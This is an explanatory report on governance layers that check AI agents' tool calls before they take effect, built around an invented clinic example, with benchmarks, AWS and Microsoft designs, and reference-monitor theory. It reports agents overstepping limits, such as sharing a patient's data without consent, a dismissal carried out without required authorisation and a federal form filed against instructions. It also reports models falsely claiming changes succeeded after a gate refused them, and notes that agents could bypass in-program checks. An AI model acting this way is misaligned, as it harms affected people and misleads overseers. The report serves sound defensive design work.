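# Governance layers for AI agents in regulated work: enforcing limits at the moment an agent acts

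## What is a governance layer, and how does it differ from a written policy?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software. Companies, hospitals and public bodies now let agents write to patient and customer records, file forms, move money and send messages, much of it in regulated work. A governance layer is everything around the agent that limits and records its actions, including the identity it works under, the rules that apply to it, the approvals it needs and a log of decisions. Its central component, the gate, receives each proposed action and determines whether it takes effect. A written policy, by contrast, is a set of rules in ordinary language for people or a model to follow, and it works only to the extent that they follow it.

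The language model inside an agent produces only text. It can act because the software around it treats some of that text as a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and supplies its arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient, a subject and a body. The software runs the operation and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes its next request. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that nobody fixes the order or number of these steps in advance, and that two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ. The steps an agent has taken so far on a task are its path. An organisation therefore cannot inspect the agent's procedure once, as it might with a conventional program, and assume that the inspection covers every later run. It can, however, check each request at the point of action, after the agent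 makes the request and before the software runs it.

A reader may notice a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent's wrong action changes a record, form or account that other people rely on and usually have no reason to check again. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses the term "silent wrong state" for a change that policy forbids but software accepts, such as the removal of a booking, when neither an error message nor the agent's own report reveals the violation. In its tests of a low-cost agent, 78% of the observed failures were of this kind. Some actions also cannot be undone. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), a test of agents that help patients obtain care, gives the examples of submitting an appeal and releasing records to the wrong party. Official filings carry a similar risk. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) relays a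 disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that its agents submitted a federal form against instructions.

### One sentence of policy in four forms

An invented example illustrates the difference between a policy and a governance layer. A patient at a small clinic has had a knee operation and needs physiotherapy, which her insurer will pay for only if it approves the treatment beforehand. The clinic's AI agent updates her follow-up status in the records, submits the insurer's authorisation form with her diagnosis, and emails her the details of her next appointment. If the agent marks her follow-up "complete" too early, she drops off the nurse's list for follow-up calls. If it enters the wrong diagnosis, the error becomes part of the insurer's file on her. If it uses an old email address, a stranger could learn about her treatment.

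The clinic's policy contains the sentence "no patient data leaves the clinic without approval". This rule applies to the form and the email, but not to the status update, which stays inside the clinic and needs a different rule. It leaves open who must approve, whether approval is needed for each message or once for a whole course of treatment, and whether an appointment time counts as patient data when it goes to the patient herself. Staff settle these questions by habit or by asking a colleague. For an agent, the clinic can express the rule in four different forms.

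| Form of the sentence | What it can prevent | What it leaves to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Staff document | Nothing by itself | Finding the passage, understanding it, obeying it |
| Instruction in the model's prompt | Nothing with certainty, though violations become rarer | Judging what counts as patient data and as approval, then obeying |
| Access permission | Any use of a tool, account or record that the agent lacks | Every choice within the tools it has |
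| Rule at the gate | Any email or form that the rule covers and that has no recorded approval | Whether to propose the action, the truth of the contents, anything outside the rule |

A written policy influences staff through training, supervision and the risk of losing their jobs. These don't affect an agent, which also has to open the file before it can apply the policy. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test based on healthcare administration, found that agents opened an average of 29.3% of the handbook policies that the correct procedure called for across 6,750 trials. Opening a policy also doesn't ensure that an agent will follow it. In the failures where an agent had made up an entry on a form or record, it had opened about two thirds of the relevant policies.

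Vasudevan and colleagues report results closer to the clinic's sentence. Their test uses 47 simulated cases drawn from real patient-advocacy work and is named after Baba, the organisation with which all three authors are affiliated. Agents could load a general guide on consent, and did so in 76% of runs. They still acted without the necessary permission at least once in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the runs in which they did not read it. Since the agents chose whether to read the guide, it may account for little of that ten-point difference. Among the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 broke procedure. The most common permission failure across all runs was exchanging patient information without consent, with 584 incidents. In one case, an agent asked a patient whether it could contact his primary care office, and he agreed. It then booked an evaluation at a wheelchair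 clinic he had never authorised, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and cited his consent for the other office.

Real policies are also long. In *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), agents did office tasks under company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, and passed a trial only if they met every criterion. The best of thirty model configurations passed 36.2% of trials in July 2026. By November, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 52.3%, on the leaderboards that the test's maker publishes alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests. Surge AI sells training data and test environments to AI developers, so hard tests are part of its business. A failed trial doesn't necessarily mean the agent did something forbidden, because only 28% of the criteria concern forbidden acts and the rest concern work left undone. Scores are also rising fast, and a clinic reading this in a year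 should expect higher ones.

Putting the sentence into the model's prompt, the standing text that the model receives with every task, removes the problem of finding it. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, measured the effect on requests written to provoke a violation. Without the policy, the agent carried out at least one forbidden call in over 98% of these episodes; with the policy in its prompt, in 13 to 15%. The starting figure is high by construction, since the test keeps only requests that had already led an agent without the policy to a violating call. The remainder is more informative, and so is the price: the same instruction made the agent turn down about 9% of legitimate requests. (The authors work at Amazon's cloud division, which sells tools for building agents, and they go on to propose a trained checker as the better option.)

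An instruction is also hard to apply without the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested an agent with an organisation's rules in the prompt but without details it needed to apply them. Violations fell from 286 of 300 risky cases without the rules to 122 with them. The clinic's agent could likewise have the instruction but no way to tell whether a doctor's approval covers this insurer or whether the email address on file is still the patient's.

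An agent can break a written policy even when it has the relevant facts. In one task from Panavas and colleagues, a vice-president emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately, although the handbook requires written authorisation from one of two other named people. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, searched for that authorisation, noted that there was none, and carried out the dismissal procedure anyway. Kaptein and colleagues discuss an instruction almost identical to the clinic's, "never send emails containing customer data without approval", and conclude that it makes a violation less likely but provides no mechanism to stop one. Two of them work at the Dutch company Kyvvu and may have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the test results are consistent with it.

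An access permission can block an action whatever the model writes. If the agent's account has no right to send email, no email goes out. Good permissions follow the principle of least privilege, which means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that security engineers still draw on, states this principle. Its main reason is that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or an error. It adds that if someone does misuse a privilege, there are fewer programs to audit. Under this principle, the clinic's agent can open only the records of the patients it is working on, and it has no access to payroll.

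This agent needs email and the insurer's portal to do its job, but once the clinic grants access to them, a plain permission allows approved and unapproved messages alike. Every violation in Shang and colleagues' test set uses a tool that the agent may use, so a list of permitted tools would catch none of them. They built the set that way on purpose, so it doesn't show how common such violations are in practice, but both of the clinic's risky actions are of this kind. Permissions can be narrower than whole tools. For example, the clinic could allow email only to addresses in a patient's record. A permission becomes more like a rule at the gate as it takes into account more of a call's arguments and circumstances, and there is no sharp line between the two.

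Someone has to turn the sentence into a condition that the gate can evaluate. For example, when an email or form submission would send anything from a patient's record outside the clinic, the gate could check for an approval by an authorised member of staff that names this patient and this recipient. If there is none, it would hold the action, suspending it until an authorised person or system decides. This is a fixed rule, which means that it uses no language model and gives the same decision for the same inputs. It applies even if the agent has forgotten the policy, misread it, or taken instructions from a stranger's email. *Agenra* (2026) is a recent design for such a gate, explicitly intended to block violating calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

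The agent still decides whether to write to the patient and what to tell her, and an approved email can carry the wrong date. As *Agenra* acknowledges, the gate cannot enforce a requirement that nobody has installed. If someone has corrupted the address directory, the gate can apply its rule correctly and still let the message go to the wrong place. A refusal also does not control what the agent does next. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested 19 models in 2,337 runs in which a gateway could block any change to company data. All 19 made false claims at least once, typically by telling a customer or colleague that a change had gone through after the gateway had refused it. At the clinic, the same failure would be telling the patient that her request was on its way after the gate had held the insurer's form.

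The rules themselves can also be bad. *Reason Less, Verify More* audited its gates one by one and found that one was right in all 161 of its refusals. Another had a precision of only 5%, so most of its refusals stopped actions that would have broken no rule and done no harm.

### The reference monitor

The idea of a checkpoint that every request must pass is about fifty years older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about malicious users who were authorised to use it. It concluded that protection had to be part of the process that controls what running programs can access. Like those users, the clinic's agent has legitimate access to the system,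 and even if it is not malicious, nobody can guarantee that its next request will be appropriate.

Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a design in which the system checks every attempt by any program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism, and they apply to a gate with little change.

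The check must always run. Anderson reasoned that if the system suspends it for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards as the checker. A Honeywell operating system of the period failed to meet this requirement because it confined each user's program to its own memory but lifted the restriction whenever the system's supervisor program worked on that user's behalf. The clinic would make the same mistake if its agent's emails passed through the gate but the agent could also log in to the insurer's website through an ordinary browser. A guarantee requires what Kaptein and colleagues call enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing the check, rather than voluntary compliance, where the agent chooses whether to consult the checker.

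The mechanism must also be tamper-proof. An agent that can edit the rules, or write "approved" in the field the gate checks, is not under control. Checks built into the agent's own program have the same weakness, because an agent that can write and run code could in principle write code to bypass them.

It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly and is always invoked. The Honeywell system, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too big. *Agenra* is a modern attempt to meet this standard. Its core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. A checker model, a second language model that judges the agent's proposed actions, cannot meet Anderson's standard because nobody can test a large model's behaviour completely. It may still be useful for questions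 that no fixed rule can answer, provided that a simpler mechanism enforces its verdict.

Saltzer and Schroeder extended the requirement of constant invocation and called it complete mediation. The system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when engineers are most inclined to switch checks off. For agents, this means that no relevant action can take effect without passing the gate. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the checker needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. At the clinic, the gate must identify which agent is making the request and for whom. They also advised caution about reusing stored decisions. If the patient withdraws her consent on Tuesday, an approval that the gate stored on Monday must lapse.

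Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access unless something permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in a list of permissions usually causes a refusal that somebody soon complains about, while an error in a list of prohibitions usually lets something through unnoticed in normal use. A gate that fails closed extends the principle to breakdowns by refusing actions when it is unavailable or cannot decide. But if the clinic's approval database goes down on a Friday, the patient's physiotherapy form has to wait until it is back. Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and said that a departure from one was a reason to review the design carefully.

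Anderson's version of the reference monitor also depends on the system having reliably identified its users, and on other measures to protect the equipment and communication lines. Its table of permissions records only who may do what to which object, but the risk in an outgoing email can depend on what the agent read earlier.

### What the written policy still does

Whoever writes the rule the gate enforces needs to know the policy's purpose. The wording of the clinic's policy doesn't make clear whether an appointment reminder to the patient herself should wait for a doctor's signature. Because the policy exists to protect patients' privacy, the reminder probably shouldn't need one.

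The policy also assigns responsibility. A gate can check for an approval, but only the policy can establish whose approval counts and who answers for a mistake. A representative handbook from those Panavas and colleagues used has 19 sections, including definitions, contacts, priorities and escalation paths, and a procedure in one section may depend on an authority named in another. Responsibility for the governance layer itself is often unsettled. A 2026 blog article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, proposes that security staff set the objectives and escalation thresholds, platform engineers build and run the shared system, and application teams connect their agents to it. This is one practitioner's opinion and isn't backed by data, but the article plausibly warns that the control fails if any of these groups thinks it is someone else's job.

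Some cases are unforeseen, and others can't be expressed as a rule. Vasudevan and colleagues wrote 76 prohibitions that software could check across their 47 cases. The same cases contained 134 rules of conduct that needed someone to judge what the agent had written, and they left these out of the automatic grading. The proportion will differ elsewhere, but rules that need judgement are common in any caring profession. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before the system permits access, and they valued it because it lets a person judge whether the access is needed.

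Suppose the knee patient arrives in a hospital's emergency department late on a Saturday, and the hospital emails the clinic for a list of her medicines. The agent proposes to send the list, but the gate correctly holds the message because no one has approved it. The doctor who normally gives approval is away. If the policy names the nurse on call as deputy and explains what the restriction is for, she has both the authority to decide and a basis for her decision. The gate then only has to check that her approval is valid.

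## What happens between an agent's request and its effect?

Before a tool call takes effect, a governance layer has to establish which agent made it, what the call would do and which rules apply. Even if the rules permit the call, the layer may alter it or remove part of the result before the agent reads it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence in detail for a design called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, in which the rules operate outside the stream of text that the model reads and writes. Its authors work at Redpanda, a data-software company that runs a version of the design in production, so they have an interest in its success. They have also released a simplified prototype.

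Two large cloud companies offer their own governance layers. In March 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released a service that checks tool calls at a gateway, a server between agents and their tools (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). In April, Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, free open-source software that developers can build into an agent's program.

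### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the clinic's agent needs the knee patient's diagnosis to fill in the insurer's form. It requests the records of everyone waiting for physiotherapy, up to 500 patients, although it could request hers alone. The record system would return them all, because the agent's account has access to them.

The layer first binds an identity to the call. The platform that runs the agent attaches this identity outside the arguments that the model writes, so the agent cannot pass itself off as another agent with looser rules. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop's rule about bulk discounts. The customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model cannot alter, but the number of items comes from the model's tool call. The rule can therefore refuse a number below 50 but cannot establish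 that a customer asked for 50 when the model enters that number.

Next, a component called a connector translates the call into terms that rules can refer to: an operation (list), a resource (patient records) and the fields involved, such as diagnosis and home address. This is difficult because many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two, and most MCP tools lack a description of what they return. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, of which only 234 declared the structure of their output. For the rest, somebody has to write that description and keep it up to date. If the clinic's software supplier adds a field for psychiatric history and nobody updates the connector, the rules won't cover that field.

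The layer then selects the rules that match this agent, operation and resource. AWS writes its rules in Cedar, an open-source language in which each rule permits or forbids an operation. The gate refuses a call if no rule permits it, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides any permits. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund tool that only a user called John may use. The English description sets his limit at "$500 or less", but the rule below it permits only amounts under $500. The gate enforces the rule, so John could not refund exactly $500.

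At the clinic, the rules permit the search with conditions, so the layer changes the request to meet them. It adds a requirement that the patients be on the agent's current work list and cuts the limit from 500 to 20. The new requirement has to apply together with the agent's own filter, and Millstone and colleagues require the call to be refused if the connector can't guarantee that. Record updates need more care than searches because leaving out a field may keep the old value in one system and erase it in another. Their design therefore drops a field only if the connector's description marks the omission as harmless.

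The layer runs the search with a credential that the agent never holds, so the agent can't use it to log in by another route. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, describes a gateway that swaps the caller's access token for one limited to a single client organisation's data. Microsoft's toolkit leaves more to its users. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit doesn't track which keys and tokens an agent is holding, so an agent that received an email token for one task may still have it during the next.

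AWS's gateway rewrites a request before evaluating the rules, while the Redpanda design reshapes it only after the gate's decision. With AWS's order, the rules apply to the request in its final form, but the custom code that rewrites it needs as much trust as the rules. Redpanda's order is safe only because its reshaping steps can narrow a request but not widen it.

When the results come back, the layer filters them before the agent sees them. It discards records of patients outside the work list, in case the record system failed to apply that restriction. It then removes fields that the agent doesn't need, such as home addresses, and masks sensitive strings in the remaining free text. It has to discard whole records first because the test for keeping a record may depend on a field that a later step removes. Removing a field guarantees that its value is absent from this response, but Millstone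 and colleagues promise only best effort for masking, which depends on recognising a pattern.

A bad read can cause harm, even if it looks harmless next to a bad write. The model chooses its next call partly from what it has just read, and that text may contain a secret or instructions that a stranger planted.

Finally, the layer records the call and the decision in the decision log. Microsoft notes that its toolkit's log shows what an agent attempted and whether the gate allowed it, but does not prove that the action succeeded.

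### Deciding and enforcing

One piece of software can make a decision and another can enforce it. Security engineers call them the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. Microsoft introduced the *Agent Control Specification* in June 2026 as the part of its toolkit that evaluates rules. The specification only makes decisions, and the program that runs the agent, called the "host", has to act on them. At eight moments in the agent's work, including before and after each tool call, the host submits a description of the situation and receives a verdict.

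Microsoft gives the example of an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. The agent proposes a message to an outside address, the host submits the call for a decision, and the answer is "deny". The email still goes out if the host's programmer has neglected to block denied calls.

The separation lets security staff write a rule once and use it for agents built with different software. In the email example, hosts in two programming languages load the same rules and get the same verdict. The decision component also keeps no memory between calls, which makes it easier to test but means the host has to supply everything relevant each time. If the agent read a confidential file ten minutes ago and the host leaves that out, the verdict won't reflect it.

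*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes one component that decides on each action and four places that enforce the decision: the network, the identity system, the endpoint (the device on which the agent works) and the data. Tallam's design makes the decision only once because each of the four places has only part of the context. The clinic's firewall, for instance, can recognise an outside address but has no record of the patient's consent. An action goes ahead only if every relevant place has applied the decision.

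Tallam, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, measured decision times of a few millionths of a second in a prototype, but has not tested the full architecture with live agents. Microsoft reports that evaluating its rules takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, and that a governed exchange between agents on different machines takes 5 to 50 milliseconds. Delay is therefore unlikely to be a problem for fixed rules, but it could become one when a decision needs a checker model or a person.

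### Allow, change, hold or refuse

A gate that can only allow or refuse requests will block a lot of useful work. If the knee patient's record contains one paragraph the agent must not read, refusing the whole record protects the paragraph but leaves the insurer's form unfinished. Most recent designs therefore have four outcomes, under various names.

| Outcome | Millstone and colleagues | Microsoft's specification | AWS's policy service |
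|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Permit | Allow, or allow with a warning | A permit matches and no forbid does |
| Change | Narrow the request or trim the response | Transform | Separate functions around the rules |
| Hold | Defer | Escalate to an approver | No direct equivalent |
| Refuse | Deny | Deny | A forbid matches, or no permit does |

Changing a request or response lets the permitted part through, but it can mislead the agent. An agent that asked for 500 patient records and received 20 might report that only 20 patients are waiting. A warning that some records are missing would prevent this mistake but could also reveal that protected records exist.

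The insurer's form is a natural case for a hold. The gate stores the proposed submission and sends nothing, and the agent learns only that the call is pending. If nobody with authority answers before a deadline, the gate refuses the call. An approval must apply to the exact call stored, or the agent could change the diagnosis after the nurse has approved the form. Redpanda's production system ties each approval to the approver, the policy version and a digital fingerprint of the request.

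AWS treats approval as a condition on a later call. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a rule that permits a sale of shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock, in the same quantity, within the previous hour. Without that approval, the gate refuses the sale, and the agent has to try again after approval. Cedar can't express such a rule because it evaluates each request alone (InfoQ, 2026), so AWS added a second language, Dogwood, that can refer to earlier events. Those events must belong to the same session, which the calling software chooses. If a rule allows three refunds per session, the count therefore restarts at zero when the software opens a new session.

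In the Redpanda design, an agent whose request is refused receives a failure message that doesn't give the reason or name the rule. This reveals less to an agent looking for gaps, but it also gives a well-behaved agent little help in correcting its request. Tallam adds a fifth possibility, rollback, which undoes an action after it has taken effect. Rollback could work for the patient's follow-up status but not for an email she has already read.

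### The data owner's ceiling

The person who builds an agent usually wants it to have broad access, and the person responsible for the data may not. Millstone and colleagues give each of them a separate policy. The owner policy, from whoever is responsible for the data, sets the most that any agent can do with it. The agent policy applies to one agent and can only narrow that grant. For a search, the two combine as follows:

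- The agent receives only records that meet the conditions in both policies.
- The lower of the two limits on the number of records applies.
- The agent receives only fields that appear on both lists.
- The stricter decision wins: a refusal beats a hold, and a hold beats permission.

Suppose the clinic's owner policy lets office agents list up to 200 patients with their names, diagnoses and insurers. The builder of the form-filling agent writes a policy that lets it list up to 20 patients at a time, only those with open insurance requests, with their names, diagnoses, insurers and home addresses. The agent can list up to 20 such patients but can't see their addresses, because the owner never granted access to addresses.

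In the paper's notation, slightly simplified, T(X) is the set of exchanges that X allows, S is the owner policy, A is the agent policy and C is the credential that the layer uses. The central guarantee is T(S, A) ⊆ T(S), which means that the two policies together never allow anything that the owner policy alone would not. It holds because each step in combining the policies takes an overlap or a minimum, which can't be larger than either of its parts. Everything that happens lies in T(S, A) ∩ T(C), so an exchange can happen only if both the combined policies and the credential allow it. The proof assumes that the agent's identity is correct, that every call passes the gate and that the connector describes the data accurately.

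An agent without a policy of its own can do anything the owner's ceiling allows, so the form-filling agent would gain access if it could shed its identity. The ceiling may also be too high. Software can find contradictory or useless rules, but it can't tell whether the owner meant to grant what the policy grants.

Tallam applies the same principle to chains of delegation. If a doctor gives a job to a planning agent, which passes part of it to a form-filling agent, the form-filling agent has only the authority that all three share. Millstone and colleagues found no equivalent two-tier arrangement in AWS's documentation. A clinic could approximate one in Cedar, since an extra "forbid" rule can only narrow access, but it would have to control carefully who can write "permit" rules.

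### Where the gate can stand

A gate inside the agent's own program has the most context, because it can check the user's request, everything the model has read, each tool call and the draft of the final answer. Microsoft's toolkit can work this way, and Microsoft lists ready-made integrations with several popular agent frameworks. But an agent may be able to bypass any check built into its own program. Microsoft describes the toolkit as middleware that doesn't isolate the agent at the operating-system or hardware level, and recommends adding containers and network restrictions. If a developer installs the toolkit without loading any rules, it allows every action by default, though a dashboard may still show the agent as "governed".

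A tool gateway can act as a single checkpoint for many agents, and security staff can change its rules without changing the agents' code. AWS's service works this way, and it blocks everything by default once an administrator attaches a set of rules. Microsoft also describes a version of its toolkit that sits between agents and MCP servers, and InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) lists a standalone Azure AI Gateway among the company's November announcements. A gateway can check the agent's identity, the operation, its arguments and the response. It doesn't normally have access to the agent's conversation with the user or its final answer, and it can't control traffic that takes another route.

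AWS's gateway also omits tools that an agent could never use from the list it shows the agent, so the model is unlikely to attempt them. Millstone and colleagues warn that hiding a tool doesn't replace checking each call.

A gate in the system of record, such as the clinic's patient database, covers every route to the data, including those used by staff and overnight jobs. It also has the current state of the record, so it can refuse to book an appointment slot that someone else has just taken. But it usually has no information about the agent's task. Millstone and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise one engineering project using an account that can access many. The database would allow the agent to read another project, even though that isn't part of the job. A database also can't take account of what the agent read elsewhere, and an organisation can install rules only in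 systems it controls, which excludes systems such as an insurer's portal.

Some agents operate web pages by clicking and typing, often because the site offers no other interface. A gate at the screen can block whole websites and read a form's contents just before submission. But the request it receives may be only "click here", and the same button can save a draft on one page and submit it on the next. Translating clicks into operations is therefore much harder than translating tool calls, and a redesign of the site can break the translation. The gate may also miss what the page does out of view, such as saving each field as soon as the agent fills it in. The nearest equivalent in Tallam's architecture is enforcement at the endpoint. Neither Tallam nor Millstone and colleagues tested an agent of this kind, so these strengths and weaknesses are inferred from how web pages work.

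The clinic will probably need several of these gates. A gateway could apply the rules about consent and the agent's task, the patient database could limit the damage from calls that bypass the gateway, and the insurer's portal might need a gate at the screen.

### A test with simulated business software

Millstone and colleagues tested their prototype on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira, which companies use to track projects, and ServiceNow, which handles requests to IT and other departments. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Stronger models have since overtaken all four. They ran each task three times in each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials.

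The main comparison was between agents with six data-handling rules in their prompt and the same agents and rules plus the gate. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change went through.

| Share of trials | No rules | Rules in prompt | Rules in prompt, plus gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
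| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The gate cut observed failures from 57.6% to 0.2%. Some scenarios had many more variants than others. When each scenario is given equal weight, the estimated drop in failures is 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9. This is the better estimate of the effect, but neither figure describes ordinary office work, because the tasks were chosen so that the rules would usually apply.

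With the six rules in the prompt, the agents revealed far less in their answers, but the rules barely reduced what they read. Someone who judged the agents by their answers alone would have thought the data was much safer than it was.

A reviewer model that checked the agent's messages had a similar limitation, because the agent had already read the data or made the change by the time the reviewer received a message. In a separate comparison on Claude Sonnet, failures occurred in 58.6% of trials with the reviewer and in none with the gate. The reviewer also needed 930 extra model calls.

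Another set of trials on Sonnet supports changing calls as well as refusing them. Controls that could only refuse calls, narrow searches and filter out whole records prevented failure in 46.7% of trials. Removing sensitive fields raised this to 69.4%. Masking other fields and restricting which ones the agent could update raised it to 88.6%, and masking patterns in free text raised it to 100%.

The gate reduced unweighted task fulfilment from 79.1% to 60.9%. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy refused or held, and none of these counted as fulfilled. On the other 59, the rate was about 73%. The results can't show how often the gate would block calls unnecessarily in normal use, because only five tasks involved calls that should have passed unchanged.

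Many of the completions that the gate prevented were unsafe. With the gate, the share of trials that were both safe and useful rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. When each scenario is weighted equally, the gain was 21.8 points. A language model judged the work's usefulness, and no person checked its judgments. With a second model as judge, the weighted gain was 19.1 points.

On 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker that adapted its requests to the agent's replies. The attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs without the gate and in 2 of 227 with it. A bug made the simulated software mishandle some combined search filters in 116 of the main trials. Excluding those trials lowers the estimated reduction in failures from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

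The test did not cover production write controls, durable human approval, or rules that apply over time, such as a limit on total spending. The prototype could put a call on hold but could not release it after approval. These are large omissions for the clinic, because submitting the insurer's form involves both a write and an approval. The trials also did not use the live Jira and ServiceNow services or an MCP connection.

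Some information still leaked even though the gate removed what its rules required, because agents could draw inferences from what was left. Across all 1,065 trials with the full gate, four final answers contained a protected email address that the gate had withheld from the agent. The agents had worked it out from other information they were allowed to read. In a separate trial, an agent learned something about hidden values from the number of records its searches matched. Millstone and colleagues suggest less exact counts, minimum group sizes and limits on repeated searches as possible defences against leaks through counts, but they tested none of them.

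## How does a written policy become rules a machine can enforce?

A gate can enforce only some kinds of policy sentence, so whoever translates a policy has to sort its sentences first. Most of the clinic's handbook would fall under four headings.

| Kind of sentence | Invented example | What a gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | "The agent must not change a diagnosis." | Refuse the call |
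| Precondition | "No patient data leaves the clinic without approval." | Refuse or hold the call until the approval exists |
| Obligation | "If the insurer refuses treatment, tell the patient within two working days." | Block other actions in the meantime |
| Judgement | "Send the insurer only what is reasonably necessary." | Check that an authorised person has made the judgement |

Real policy sentences are often harder to classify. One airline policy lists the grounds on which a customer can cancel a flight, such as having booked it in the last 24 hours. The sentence grants a permission, but a gate must enforce the matching prohibition and refuse any cancellation that meets none of the grounds. That translation is correct only if the list is complete.

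Words such as "suitable" and "reasonable" do not translate directly into rules a machine can check. The clinic could replace "reasonably necessary" with a list of the fields on the insurer's form, require a nurse to record a decision, or use a checker model that reads the policy at each call. The list is easy to enforce, but it is a new policy, so someone with authority should decide whether it is right. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which uses a language model to extract rules from policy documents, warns that ambiguous language can produce incomplete or wrong rules.

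### Why blocking cannot make something happen

Obligations were already hard to enforce before AI agents. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it observes a program step by step and stops it before a forbidden step. Because such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later, it can enforce a policy only if every violation happens at a definite point.

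In Schneider's notation, slightly simplified, σ is one run of the program, σ[..i] is the first i steps of that run, and Γ is the set of runs that the policy accepts. An enforceable policy has to satisfy this condition:

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is some i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

Computer scientists call a policy a safety property if every run that breaks it does so by a particular step, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. "No email without approval" is a safety property because no later step can unsend the email.

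Schneider's counterexample is a sale in which a customer who has paid must receive the service. The seller could still provide the service after any delay, so the violation is never final at any step. A monitor can forbid a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

A monitor can tell when a program has missed a real-time deadline, but it can't prevent the violation. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing even if the monitor stops the program, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit.

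The clinic can rewrite part of the agent's duty to tell a patient of an insurer's refusal as a precondition: the agent may not close a refused request until a message has gone to the patient. The gate can then guarantee that no refused request is closed without a message, though some requests may stay open forever. This is better than blocking all the agent's other calls about the patient until the agent has told her, because that might delay something more urgent and the agent could still abandon the task.

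A layer that can take actions of its own has more options. One policy in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) requires an in-car agent to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The compiled rule names the operation that reads the window positions, compares each position with 20, and fills in the arguments of a call to close each window above the limit. This works because the duty consists of a few calls with known arguments. A duty to explain a refused treatment to a patient is much harder to specify in advance.

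### Keeping track of duties

In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) propose representing duties explicitly. Deontic logic is the logic of permission and duty, and their prototype, AgenticRei, has rules for permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which waive obligations. They argue that languages such as Cedar can only permit or forbid actions, so a policy author who wants to impose a duty has to build it from separate rules that check for earlier events.

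In one example, an agent is allowed to install software on a company computer but must notify the chief information security officer. When the gate permits the installation, the layer records this duty with a deadline and adds it to the result the agent receives. If the deadline passes without a notification, the layer raises an alert.

In another example, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment unless it presents an approval from the treasury authority named in the policy. A payment above a legal threshold also creates a duty to file a report with the US financial-crime authority within 15 days. A dispensation removes that duty if the other party is legally exempt. When two rules conflict, explicit priorities determine which one applies, so the outcome doesn't depend on the order in which the rules were written.

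Schneider's limit still applies. The layer creates the duty with certainty, but it can only track whether the agent fulfils it, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. They plan to accept signed receipts as proof of fulfilment. Their evidence so far consists of worked examples and timings of under 10 milliseconds per decision, and the prototype only simulates credential checks. A list of open duties with deadlines would still help the clinic, because a nurse could call the patient if the agent had not written to her.

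### How NOMOS compiles a policy

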